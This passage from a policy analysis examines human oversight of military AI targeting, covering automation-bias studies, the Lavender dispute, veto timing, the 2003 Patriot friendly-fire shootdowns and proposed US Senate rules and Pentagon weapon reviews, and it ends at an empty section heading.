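AI-style labels made little difference to the decisions of trainee officers in Australia. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, showed 54 trainees video clips of a person approaching friendly troops and asked whether to shoot. Some clips had correct labels, some had wrong ones, and some had none. In one series, trainees decided correctly 79% of the time with correct labels, 78% with none and 76% with wrong ones. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for labels to matter, so they blurred it for another 27 trainees, and again found no significant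 effect.

The second group was small, so the result doesn't rule out a moderate effect. It also provides little evidence about analysts who never see the target themselves. Someone deciding from a phone record whether a man is a militant has no check equivalent to looking at his hands.

People may also defer to advice whether it comes from a machine or a person. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 62 US cadets worked with either a robot or a human assistant for three months, then faced a dilemma about sacrificing soldiers or civilians. When the assistant advised minimising total deaths, 48% changed their judgement, and the rate was almost the same for robot and human assistants. When the assistant then gave the opposite advice, 28 of those 30 cadets changed again. The dilemma had no correct answer, so the study measured influence,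 not error, and it had no comparison group that answered repeatedly without advice. The results are still a reason to worry about any recommendation that arrives just before a decision.

### Whether explanations, training and warnings help

Explanations made people more willing to trust software, but it is less clear that they helped anyone catch its mistakes. In the Israeli experiments, giving participants more detail led them to trust software as much as human intelligence. That is an improvement if the software was right, but a persuasive explanation of a wrong target would make matters worse. Kahn and colleagues warn that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can encourage misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

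Evidence from police is thinner. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested text and visual explanations of software that predicts crime hotspots. Serving Dutch officers hesitated to take part because of the debate over the EU's AI Act, so the researchers recruited 12 retired ones. Twelve people, divided between types of explanation, are too few to show whether explanations work.

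Training looks more promising, and the West Point result is the best argument for it. All cadets learn about AI and about making decisions in combat. But they weren't randomly assigned to West Point, and they differed from the public in other ways. They scored 77% in the practice rounds, against 52% for the public, and took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but they acknowledge that they can't prove training caused it. The sample of mistakes was also small, since the cadets followed wrong AI advice only 20 times in the easier rounds.

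The kind of training probably matters. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who had seen a system's errors in training became better at spotting them later. A targeting course could give analysts this experience by planting wrong targets in exercises, then showing each analyst which ones they had approved.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) found that a simple warning did little at first. Participants sorted patterns of dark and light cells with help from a simulated AI that gave wrong advice on one type of pattern. On those patterns, warned participants made errors 32% of the time and unwarned participants 35%, compared with 4% for people who worked without the AI. The warning helped more in a second phase, when the error rate was 15% for warned participants and 24% for unwarned ones.

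Making it easier to disagree with a machine may work better than warning people to be careful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they already had a favourable view of AI. The artillery targeter who kept clicking "accept" was using this kind of software. Rejecting a target should take no more clicks than approving it.

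Having people judge a case before they see the software's answer also seems to help. Sterz and colleagues report that it partly counters the influence of the machine's suggestion, although people like systems that work this way less. This is impractical for a first search through thousands of images, but an analyst could do it for the much smaller number of targets that reach a final review.

Rest is harder to arrange in war. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a 2025 study of undersea threat detection, found that automatic cues did not improve detection while participants were alert, but detection with the cues held up as they tired. However, tired participants became more confident in their false alarms, so a supervisor can't rely on an exhausted analyst's confidence.

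### The dispute over Lavender

The facts about Lavender are in dispute. According to +972 Magazine, the system marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants in the early weeks of the war. Officers described spending about 20 seconds on each before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, even though an internal check of a sample had found that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

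If the officers confirmed only that a target was a man, their check could not have exposed Lavender's errors, which concerned whether the man was a militant. The officers could refuse a target, but they lacked the information they needed to decide when to do so.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. According to an article in the law journal *JUSTICE*, only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. That principle is compatible with the reported review times, since a commander can make a final decision in 20 seconds.

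Kahn and colleagues offer a third account, in which Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. Citing later reporting by the Washington Post, they consider the early stories of decisions made within seconds probably incorrect. If they are right, the operators were not careless, but their commanders had decided how much error to tolerate.

The remedy depends on which account is right. If operators rushed, they needed more time, better information and perhaps different training. If commanders set the standard too low, someone with authority over them would have to raise it. Review times and rejection rates would help settle the matter, but the military has not published them.

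The wariness Israeli personnel showed in the experiments doesn't settle the question either, because they knew researchers were watching and nobody was waiting for the next target. According to a reader's summary of the paper posted on Schneier on Security, participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. Such feelings were presumably stronger in the weeks after the attacks of 7 October 2023 than in a study.

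### An illustrative calculation of time and error

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets in 24 hours, roughly the pace of the first day in Iran. The following figures are illustrative and don't describe any actual operation. A single team reviewing the targets one at a time would have 86 seconds for each. Twenty reviewers working separately, each on one 12-hour shift, would have 14.4 minutes for each.

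If 10% of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong and reviewers catch half of the errors, they approve 50 wrong targets. If they catch 90%, they approve 10. In general, the number of wrong targets approved is *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*), where *N* is the number of proposals, *e* is the share that are wrong, and *c* is the share of errors that reviewers catch.

| Wrong proposals per 1,000 | Share of errors caught | Wrong targets approved |
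|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 80 |
| 100 | 50% | 50 |
| 100 | 90% | 10 |
| 20 | 40% | 12 |

The 20% catch rate roughly matches how often the inexperienced radiologists got the right answer when the suggestion was wrong. The last row shows what can happen when software improves and its users check it less carefully. The software makes a fifth as many errors, but slightly more wrong targets get through than when careful reviewers checked the worse version.

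Too little time makes a proper check impossible. At 20 seconds per name, 20 reviewers could get through 37,000 names in a little over ten hours. At 14.4 minutes per name, they would need 37 days of 12-hour shifts. More time doesn't guarantee that reviewers will catch more errors, though, because a reviewer can spend 14 minutes looking at the wrong evidence.

ARI, an American advocacy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the rule, and urgent defensive systems would be exempt. Five seconds may be enough to abort an attack on something that is plainly a bus, but it is too short for anyone to check where a piece of intelligence came from. It is a quarter of the 20 seconds that +972 Magazine's sources described.

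Catching every error would not undo every effect of faster targeting. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany argue that armed forces have often held back from attacking lawful targets partly because they could find only so many. In Shereshevsky's illustration, analysts who once found 100 targets in a year might receive 50 a day from software. Even if every target were lawful, the destruction would still be far greater.

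### The objection that people make mistakes too

People make serious errors without AI, and they sometimes overrule a machine that is right. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down the airliner Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified it as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favour of their own wrong judgement. Ramos was twenty hours into a firefight when he authorised the shot that wounded his own men.

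The Australian trainees made many mistakes even without that stress. In one series of clips, the person approaching took out either a rifle or an unusually shaped camera. When the footage was clear, the person wore military clothing and the label was wrong, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 94% with the rifle and 32% with the camera. Correct labels didn't significantly improve decisions overall, so people may not use the software even when it is accurate.

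These cases show that a human check has drawbacks. Suppose the reviewers who catch half of the 100 wrong targets also reject 10% of the 900 correct ones. They stop 50 wrongful strikes but also block 90 legitimate ones. That is usually acceptable for planned strikes, because analysts can reconsider a rejected headquarters the next day, while nobody can reverse a strike on a family. It is much less acceptable for a ship under missile attack, which could sink if reviewers wrongly reject a single warning.

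Ramos makes a similar distinction between settings. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them, but not in streets where fighters hide among civilians. The Vincennes case fits this distinction fairly well, since the machine did better than the crew with air traffic, a relatively orderly setting. That doesn't show that software would do better in a city. A human check is most useful where people and software tend to make different mistakes, and researchers could measure how much those mistakes differ for a given system before anyone relied on it.

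### The argument for control in advance

A more fundamental objection is that people should exercise control during planning rather than at the moment of attack. Planners may have weeks, along with lawyers, test results and several sources of intelligence, while an operator may have 86 seconds. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions are compatible with this view. A system could meet them if it responded to the right reasons and someone who understood it had set its limits, even if nobody was watching when it fired. The limits on targets, area and duration in the UN experts' draft are controls of this kind.

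The argument is convincing where planners can foresee what would make an attack wrong and the system can detect it. For example, a ship's commander can restrict a defensive gun to objects that approach from one direction at speeds no airliner reaches. A hurried operator would add little to this safeguard and might weaken it.

The case for relying on settings chosen beforehand is much weaker for the rocket truck. Nobody planning the mission can know that the driver will stop to pick up his children, so either the software has to detect them and hold back, or a person has to be watching. Such settings can also be wrong in ways that become obvious only in use, which was part of the problem when Patriot missile crews shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

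With decision-support systems, control in advance often means choosing the confidence threshold at which the software puts someone on a list. If Kahn and colleagues are right, commanders exercised this kind of control over Lavender. A threshold can limit the number of errors, but it can't identify them. With a 10% error rate, a list of 37,000 people would include about 3,700 who didn't belong on it, and someone would still have to examine individual cases to find them.

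Commanders can give reviewers enough time to examine each target by limiting the number of targets before an operation starts. If 20 reviewers each work a 12-hour shift and need half an hour per target, they can review 480 targets a day. A commander who sends them 1,000 a day leaves them less than 15 minutes for each.

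## Stopping, overriding and bounding a system in operation

A commander can cap the number of targets before an operation starts. Once a weapon is flying or an air-defence battery is running, people can use only the controls its designers gave them. The main ones are an abort command, manual takeover, a preset response to losing the radio link, live data for the supervisor, and limits on time, area and target type. These matter most under veto control, where the system acts unless a person stops it.

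### The abort command

An operator may send an abort command after noticing a problem, such as a school bus pulling up beside the rocket truck being targeted. The command's effect depends on how far the attack has gone. Before launch, it stops the launcher from firing. A drone that is still circling can keep circling, but it remains armed and someone has to decide where it should land. A drone that is already diving can abort only if its designers gave it a way to climb away, steer into empty ground or destroy itself in the air. In the last moments before impact, none of these works.

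A command to stop an attack may also never arrive, as when a Switchblade 600 loses its data link. Even if it does arrive, the system can still start another attack, perhaps on the same target, because whatever misled it hasn't changed. Operators therefore need a second control that keeps the whole system from firing until someone has found the fault. But using it can be dangerous, because a crew that shuts down an air-defence battery during an attack may prevent one mistake and let the next missile through.

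### When a veto comes too late

Suppose a system announces an attack and gives the operator *W* seconds to stop it. The operator has to notice the alert (*n*), understand what the system is about to hit (*u*), decide (*d*) and act (*a*), and the command has to travel over the link (*l*). The veto provides control only if

*W* > *n* + *u* + *d* + *a* + *l*

As an illustration, an operator might need 3 seconds to notice a problem, 8 to understand it, 3 to decide and 1 to act, and the communications link might add 1 more, for a total of 16 seconds. If the operator has only ten seconds to veto an attack, it goes ahead six seconds before the veto could take effect, so the operator is supervising in name only. A 16-second window is also too short if 16 seconds is the typical time, because about half of all vetoes would still come too late. Designers should base the window on times measured with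 slow, tired operators who have other things to do.

In missile defence, the time an operator has to intervene depends on how far away the missile is detected and how fast it travels. A missile detected 30 kilometres away and travelling at one kilometre per second arrives in 30 seconds. If the software takes 4 seconds to classify it and the interceptor must launch 12 seconds before impact, the operator has 14 seconds but needs 16. A clearer display that cut the time to understand the situation from 8 seconds to 4 would leave two seconds to spare. Detecting the missile at 60 kilometres would give the operator 44 seconds. Spending on earlier detection may therefore increase human control more than spending on the operator's console.

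Supervising a swarm leaves less time to review each target. Suppose one operator supervises 20 drones that all find targets at about the same moment, and has 60 seconds to stop them from attacking. Noticing the alerts and sending the commands take 4 seconds in total, and reviewing each target takes 12 seconds. The operator can review only four targets, so the other 16 drones attack without review. Under approval control, those 16 would wait, which is safer for bystanders but may ruin the mission.

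One command can stop a whole swarm as quickly as it stops a single drone. That is useful if all the drones share a fault, but otherwise it cancels the correct attacks along with the wrong ones. Drones that have lost contact with the group may also never receive the command. A commander could instead stagger the attacks so that no more than four need review each minute, but this loses part of the advantage of a swarm, which is that it can overwhelm a defence by arriving all at once.

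### Limits on time, area and target type

Limits work even when nobody is monitoring the weapon, which makes them attractive where a veto would come too late. They take effect when a time limit expires, when the weapon reaches a boundary, or when its sensors detect something that isn't on the list of permitted targets. In June, two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, introduced a bill with such a rule, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026). A weapon would have to complete its engagements within a timeframe and area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions, or else break off or get more input from the operator before continuing.

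A time limit restricts how much can change after a person last looked. In Just Security's hypothetical, scouts saw a tank formation twenty minutes before the drones arrived. By then, tanks moving at 30 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where they were seen, an area of about 314 square kilometres. Cutting the delay to five minutes would reduce that area to about 20 square kilometres, a sixteenth of the size, because the area grows with the square of the time. The drones would have less ground to search and might come across fewer other vehicles.

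Limits fail when someone sets them too wide. The Coons-Reed bill contains no maximum, so a commander could comply while intending to search a whole province for a day. A geographic boundary also works only if the weapon locates itself correctly, and an enemy who fakes satellite-navigation signals can lead the weapon outside it. Limits on target type depend on correct classification, because software restricted to tanks will still attack a fuel lorry if it mistakes the lorry for a tank.

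### When the link fails

Designers have to decide in advance what a weapon does after a certain time without a signal. It can return to base, circle until the link comes back, destroy itself, carry on towards a target the operator has already selected, or start selecting targets itself.

Jamming a drone's link helps the enemy whichever way the drone is programmed to respond. If the drone abandons its mission when it loses contact, a cheap jammer is enough to defeat it. If it continues and picks its own targets, the same jammer leaves the weapon unsupervised, over ground where the enemy's civilians may be living. The threat of jamming is therefore one of the strongest military arguments for autonomy, but this loss of supervision is also one of the strongest reasons to worry about it.

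A reasonable compromise is to make the weapon break off its attack when the link fails, unless a person has individually selected the target. The weapon would still hit the rocket truck if the link failed during the dive. It would also hit the school bus if the bus arrived after the link failed, but a short time limit would keep that risk small, because the bus is much less likely to arrive within ten seconds than within ten minutes.

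Neither the Coons-Reed bill nor Senator Mark Kelly's bill prescribes what a system should do when it loses its link to its operator. Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), calls for "fail-safe mechanisms to enable manual control" when a system is jammed or spoofed (fed false signals). This makes sense for a gun on a ship, where the crew is a few metres away, but little sense for a distant drone, because jamming prevents anyone from flying it by hand.

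### Manual control and live data

Taking over is hard even where the crew can reach the controls. Someone has to realise that the automatic mode has gone wrong, and a spoofed system may appear to be working normally. The operator then has to find out what the system was doing, often in the middle of an attack, and do a job that software normally does, even though people lose skills they don't practise. Kelly's bill would require regular tests of operators' ability to identify targets, assess threats and carry out engagements manually, as well as training without satellite navigation and with poor communications. That would help, but a crew that can handle one aircraft manually may still be unable to handle thirty.

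A supervisor needs live data to decide when to use any of the other controls. At a minimum, the supervisor needs to know which target the system has selected, why, how long remains before it fires, and whether the link is working. A supervisor can miss a mistake if the screen shows too little information, or so much that the important detail is hard to find. Delay is harder to notice. If the video is five seconds old, a supervisor may see an empty road when a bus has already arrived. The screen should therefore show how old its information is and make it clear when the picture has frozen.

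### The 2003 Patriot shootdowns

Several of these controls failed together during the 2003 invasion of Iraq in Patriot, an American system that fires guided missiles at incoming missiles and aircraft. A psychologist who first worked with Patriot in the late 1970s describes its two operating modes in a 2017 essay for CNAS, a Washington think tank. The semi-automatic mode corresponds roughly to approval control, and the automatic mode to veto control.

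According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, Patriot's task in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, but it had no assigned role against aircraft.

In the early hours of 23 March, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The Register (2004), drawing on the British defence ministry's accident summary, reports that the Americans had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile. In April, another Patriot killed the US pilot Nathan White as he flew back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The system had classified his jet as a ballistic missile. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports a third incident, in which a Patriot mistakenly tracked an American fighter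 and the pilot bombed its radar, believing it belonged to an enemy missile system.

The limit on target types gave no protection, because the software put both aircraft into the two categories that Patriot was allowed to attack.

The Defense Science Board described a complex chain of failures and cautioned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. Its full report is classified, and the public summary doesn't specify which mode the batteries were in when they fired. The summary does identify three main shortfalls.

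- Identification worked very poorly. Patriot sends a coded signal that asks an aircraft to identify itself, as MIT Technology Review explains, and a friendly aircraft should answer. The board noted that many exercises had already exposed the problem, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.
- Batteries lacked a shared picture of the sky. Links between Patriot and other air-defence systems were inadequate, and a battery could be "very much alone". Some had only a weak connection even to their own battalion headquarters.
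- The operating method didn't suit the war. It was largely automatic, and the army had trained crews to trust the software. The displays and the software itself were also a poor match for the conditions.

The British ministry similarly blamed a failure of the Tornado's identification equipment. It also blamed the American troops' inexperience, their heavy reliance on technology and their lack of equipment that could have helped them recognise the aircraft.

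Trusting the software was very dangerous because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. Suppose, for illustration, that the software classified 99.9% of friendly flights correctly and mistook the other one in a thousand for missiles. It would produce 41 false alarms alongside nine real attacks, and a crew that fired at every alarm would be wrong more than four times out of five.

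Both American inquiries recommended that people do more. The board called for more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training, and for safe corridors for returning aircraft. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) describes an Army briefing from that year, which recommended running the systems manually and said that "every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units". In air-defence jargon, an autonomous unit is usually one that has lost contact with its headquarters, so the warning was probably about isolation as well as automation.

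More human involvement alone would have done little. Seeing a missile symbol, with no reply from the aircraft and no one to call, the crew had the authority to hold fire but hardly any reason to. Of the four conditions set out by Sterz and colleagues, the crew had causal power but lacked epistemic access. Better identification and communication links would have given the crew grounds to use a veto.

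The board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. This record makes the case for manual operation harder to make than the shootdowns alone would suggest.

### The design requirements in the Senate draft

The Senate Armed Services Committee put design requirements for stopping and supervising weapons into its draft of the 2027 NDAA, which is not yet law. Arms Control Today reports that the text largely follows the Coons-Reed bill (S. 4707) and incorporates substantial parts of Kelly's (S. 4682). Under the draft, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), autonomous weapons and AI capabilities would, "to the maximum extent practicable", have to:

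- allow operators to supervise them during a mission;
- include mechanisms for commanders or operators to intervene in or terminate the use of force at all stages of a mission;
- include fail-safe mechanisms for manual control when they are degraded, jammed, spoofed or under attack;
- provide enough information about their status and decision logic for operators to understand and control them;
- keep targeting records for later review;
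- operate consistently with US and international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

The list comes almost entirely from Kelly's bill, although the committee added "at all stages". It is much more concrete than "appropriate levels of human judgment", since a tester can check whether an abort mechanism exists. Unlike the other items, compliance with the law isn't a feature engineers can simply build in, because whether an attack is lawful depends on the target and the circumstances.

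The requirements for supervision, intervention and manual control apply only "when appropriate given system design", which is a large loophole. A manufacturer that builds a weapon without a data link could argue that its design makes an abort command inappropriate. Many ordinary missiles can't receive commands after launch, and Congress presumably included the phrase to avoid outlawing them. But the phrase makes the duty depend on the design it is supposed to constrain. It would be better to exempt particular kinds of munition by name and require an abort mechanism in everything else.

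The three texts also differ in their basic standards.

| | Coons-Reed | Kelly | Committee draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall standard | "Continuous and rigorous human oversight" | "Ultimate human responsibility" | "Appropriate human oversight", plus "ultimate human responsibility" |
| Stopping a system | A means to "disengage or deactivate" systems that show unintended or illegal behaviour | Mechanisms to intervene in or terminate force, where the design makes this appropriate | Both |
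| Manual control when jammed | No specific duty | Yes, where the design makes this appropriate | Same as Kelly |
| Limits on time and area | Yes | No | Yes |
| Interceptors | Exempts some supervised defences from most of its rules | Does not prohibit them if human supervision is part of the design | Exempts the same defences as Coons-Reed |

Coons and Reed's text calls for "continuous" oversight, the most demanding wording in any of the three, but the committee replaced "continuous" with "appropriate". Continuous oversight requires someone to watch all the time, whereas the Pentagon could decide that a check at launch is appropriate. Both texts still require personnel to "consistently monitor" deployed AI-enabled autonomous weapons, so the change may matter less than it seems.

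Kelly defines ultimate human responsibility as a commander's or operator's ability to exercise "informed human agency", which means understanding the setting in which the weapon operates, being able "to supervise, intervene in, or terminate" its use of force, and ensuring that it complies with the law. The word "informed" improves on the Coons-Reed wording because it means that a stop button alone is not enough. The Patriot crews would arguably have failed to meet this standard. The "or" is weaker because one could read it as allowing supervision without the power to intervene, although Kelly's separate design requirements cover both.

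Coons and Reed's requirement for a means to disengage or deactivate a system has no such qualifier, and the committee kept that requirement. The draft therefore contains an unqualified duty to provide a stop control and, later, a qualified one. Pentagon lawyers would probably rely on the qualified version because it is more specific. Congress could remove the doubt about which applies by deleting the qualifier.

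The committee also requires the Pentagon to sort weapons into two "levels of human judgment", an idea it took from Coons and Reed. Despite their name, the levels reflect how much danger a weapon poses to people if it malfunctions. Level 1 weapons pose little or no danger, and Level 2 weapons pose a moderate to high danger. The draft attaches the same six requirements to both, so Level 2 weapons need no stronger stop control than Level 1 weapons.

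The draft may not cover software that only recommends targets at all. It repeatedly refers to "artificial intelligence capabilities", which seems broad enough to include Maven, but it exempts autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems".

### Mass missile attacks and the exemption for defences

The Coons-Reed bill exempts operator-supervised weapons when they attack materiel (equipment, not people) to intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks". A saturation attack sends more missiles or drones at once than the defence can handle. The bill also exempts operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, again only against materiel.

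The bill gives no reasons, but the timing example suggests one. An operator who has 14 seconds and needs 16 for a single missile can't review thirty. The Defense Science Board criticised Patriot but made a similar point, writing that defending against heavy missile attacks would require the system's largely automatic design.

Some form of exemption for defensive systems has wide support, including among people who want tighter rules. Kelly's bill protects supervised interceptors, and both the House bill on confirming targets and ARI's five-second proposal make exceptions for defensive systems. Limiting the exemption to systems that target materiel also partly addresses the Red Cross's objection to autonomous weapons that target people.

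But aircraft are also materiel, and they carry people. The Patriot batteries of 2003 would probably have qualified for the exemption, since crews supervised them and their permitted targets were incoming missiles. Because the exemption depends on a weapon's purpose, it would apply even when a crew might well have time to check, such as on a quiet night with one suspicious radar track and dozens of friendly aircraft heading home.

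The exemption also removes more than the timing problem requires. It lifts the bill's general policy, the duty to provide a means of deactivation, the limits on time and area, and the reviews before development and fielding. The override requirement remains only because the bill defines operator-supervised weapons as ones designed to allow an override. Lack of time during an attack justifies dropping approval for each shot, but not skipping a review that takes place months earlier. The Pentagon's existing exemption is narrower in one respect, because it covers the defence of specific things such as bases, ships and vehicles, whereas the bill's exemption for saturation attacks doesn't specify what the weapon must be defending.

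The exemption for protecting drones is harder to justify. Sailors may die if a crewed ship's defences are delayed, whereas the military loses only equipment when a drone is destroyed. It is hard to see why the military should accept a greater risk of shooting down a crewed aircraft to prevent that loss.

Coons and Reed would also exempt weapons that nobody continuously monitors, under stricter conditions. The defence secretary would first have to complete the bill's review and find the weapon safer and more reliable for its intended use than supervised alternatives. The secretary would then notify the congressional defence committees, any one of which could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days. This is a better model for missile defence than a blanket exemption, because the Pentagon would have to show that removing human supervision makes a particular weapon safer.

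A narrower rule for air defence could keep every requirement that applies before a battle and relax only the approval of individual shots. Crews would normally run a battery in semi-automatic mode, switch to automatic when more missiles were coming in than they could review, and switch back when the attack ended. A crew might switch too late or forget to switch back. The Defense Science Board expected future wars to be more demanding than the one in Iraq, with missiles and aircraft to deal with at the same time, but it still recommended more operator oversight.

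## Legal review and testing before use

The Patriot crews had seconds to question a missile symbol on a screen, but officials who review a weapon before it enters service have months and can refuse it. In the United States this work takes three forms, which *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) distinguishes. Lawyers assess whether troops could use the weapon lawfully, senior officials check it against Directive 3000.09, and testers find out what it can do. All three depend on much the same evidence, so poor testing also weakens the legal and senior reviews.

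### One drone's path through Directive 3000.09

A drone might circle an area for an hour, looking for rocket trucks. While its radio link works, an operator approves each attack. If the enemy jams the link, the drone attacks any vehicle it classifies as a rocket truck.

The drone needs a senior review because no operator has selected its target when it is jammed. A type of truck isn't a specific target group, so specifying one doesn't count as selecting a target. The approval mode doesn't exempt the drone, because the Department of Defense requires the review for weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes.

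The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the drone before formal development. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman must all approve it again. Fielding means any operational use, including sending a few prototypes to a war.

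| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows it | Demonstrations with the actual displays, training and doctrine confirm it |
| Time and area | The drone will stay within intended limits, break off or ask the operator | Testing has to support this |
| Bystanders | The design and plan of use account for risks to them | Operators can use the drone with care and within the law |
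| Reliability | Test plans exist | Tests have assessed it in realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures |
| Later faults | No separate requirement | Engineers can reprogram it quickly, and someone monitors changes in its data, use and surroundings |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The first review mainly covers designs and plans. The drone's makers might have to explain what it does when it reaches its one-hour limit, or when a school bus pulls up beside a truck. By the second review, they need test results, including how often it attacks a decoy or a farm truck.

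The directive sets no specific threshold for passing. It calls for "sufficient confidence" and defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", so the reviewers have to decide what is acceptable.

A stricter standard requires more test missions. If the drone attacks the wrong vehicle in a share *p* of missions, the chance of *n* test missions without such a mistake is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. Testers therefore need about 300 missions without a mistake to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 for 0.1%. The result holds only if the test missions resemble those in the war.

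### Exemptions and waivers

Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode intended to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against urgent or mass attacks, firing only at equipment;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, again only against equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which could include some jammers.

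Exempt weapons still need testing, a legal review and a design that allows human judgment. The Pentagon also wants programmes to document why a weapon is exempt. A commander who wants to use an exempt weapon for another purpose, such as firing a ship's defensive gun at trucks ashore, needs specific approval first.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how a weapon is intended to be used, so a company could deliver the drone with its jammed-link mode switched off and describe it as semi-autonomous. Switching that mode on later would require a senior review, but a technician might be able to do it in a few minutes, and officials would have to find out about the change to enforce the requirement.

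The reviewers can also ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The waiver clause doesn't cover the directive's separate duties to test weapons and review their legality. It sets no time limit, so a waiver could remain in effect after the urgent need has ended.

Outsiders can't tell how strict the process is in practice. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the Pentagon as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive and to which weapons. If reviewers have never refused a weapon, it could be because developers prepare well or because reviewers approve everything.

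### The legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states that have joined the treaty to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The duty begins when a state studies or develops the weapon, before it buys any. The United States never ratified the protocol, but according to Wood and Hamilton it has reviewed weapons under the law of war as a matter of policy since 1974. Pentagon directive 5000.01 currently requires these reviews.

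Lawyers traditionally check whether a treaty bans a weapon, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether troops can direct it at a military target. That works well for a new bullet, which behaves much the same wherever someone fires it. A drone that uses AI to identify targets is harder to judge, because software that can tell rocket trucks from farm lorries in open desert may confuse them in a crowded town. A lawyer needs the test results to give a useful answer, and can sensibly approve the drone only for stated conditions.

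Article 36 doesn't prescribe a procedure or require states to publish their conclusions, so a state that conducts a long inquiry and one that files a short memo could both claim to have complied. But its scope is wide, covering any new "means or method of warfare" as well as weapons, which arguably includes a decision-support system that draws up target lists. On that reading, members would have to review targeting software that the Pentagon's directive mostly leaves out.

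### What the Coons-Reed bill would change

Arms Control Today describes the U.S. Senate committee's draft as codifying the existing senior review. The Coons-Reed bill, on which the draft is based, would also change the review considerably.

| | Directive 3000.09 | Coons-Reed bill |
|---|---|---|
| First review | Before formal development | Before prototyping or formal development |
| Who decides | Three officials at each stage | The research and engineering under secretary, who consults the vice chairman before fielding |
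| What it covers | Most autonomous weapons | Autonomous weapons and "artificial intelligence capabilities", with exemptions |
| How long approval lasts | Until the weapon changes substantially | Three years |
| Variants | Need a new review if they differ substantially in any of five listed respects | Count as verified if "substantially similar" |
| Waiver | The deputy secretary can waive the senior review | The under secretary can waive the updated legal review |

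Giving the decision to one under secretary would make the review faster but weaker. That official also oversees the Pentagon's research and development priorities, and the current one, Emil Michael, is its chief technology officer. He would be judging technology his own office promotes, and the policy under secretary could no longer block it.

The three-year limit is an improvement because a weapon can become more dangerous without being changed, for instance if civilians start driving the kind of truck it targets. The limit also applies to weapons that officials approved or exempted under the old process. Those already fielded would have to go through the review again as if they had never been deployed.

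The two risk levels achieve much less. The drone is plainly Level 2, because a malfunction could kill people, but the bill requires the same review for both levels. For AI capabilities, Level 2 covers software that uses legally protected personal or health data, or whose failure would severely affect a mission. Danger to civilians isn't one of the criteria, even though the bill presents the levels as a way to reduce risks to life. Putting an AI capability in Level 2 mainly triggers a privacy assessment, which would do little to protect a family if the software wrongly proposed their house as a target. The levels would be worth having if Level 2 required independent testing and a shorter period of validity.

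The legal waiver is the weakest part. The under secretary could "temporarily" waive an updated legal review "for longer than one year", with no maximum, if the Pentagon were deploying the system in a real conflict or for a compelling national interest. Troops would then begin using the weapon against people without a second legal review. A party to Additional Protocol I couldn't release itself from Article 36 in this way, since a domestic waiver doesn't remove a treaty obligation.

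### The test office

The bill relies heavily on the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation, whose office examines how weapons perform in realistic conditions. Under the directive, the director sets testing standards and evaluates the weapons on the office's oversight list. The bill would require the director to ensure that every covered weapon and AI capability, on that list or not, works as expected against an enemy who adapts.

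The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Arms Control Today. If the number of systems also doubled, the office would have a sixth as much money for each one. Congress can still restore the funding. If it doesn't, the office will probably have to rely more on data from the armed services and manufacturers, who want their weapons to pass.

Good tests also need someone with the duty to act on them, which Patriot's identification problems evidently lacked.

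### Software that changes every week

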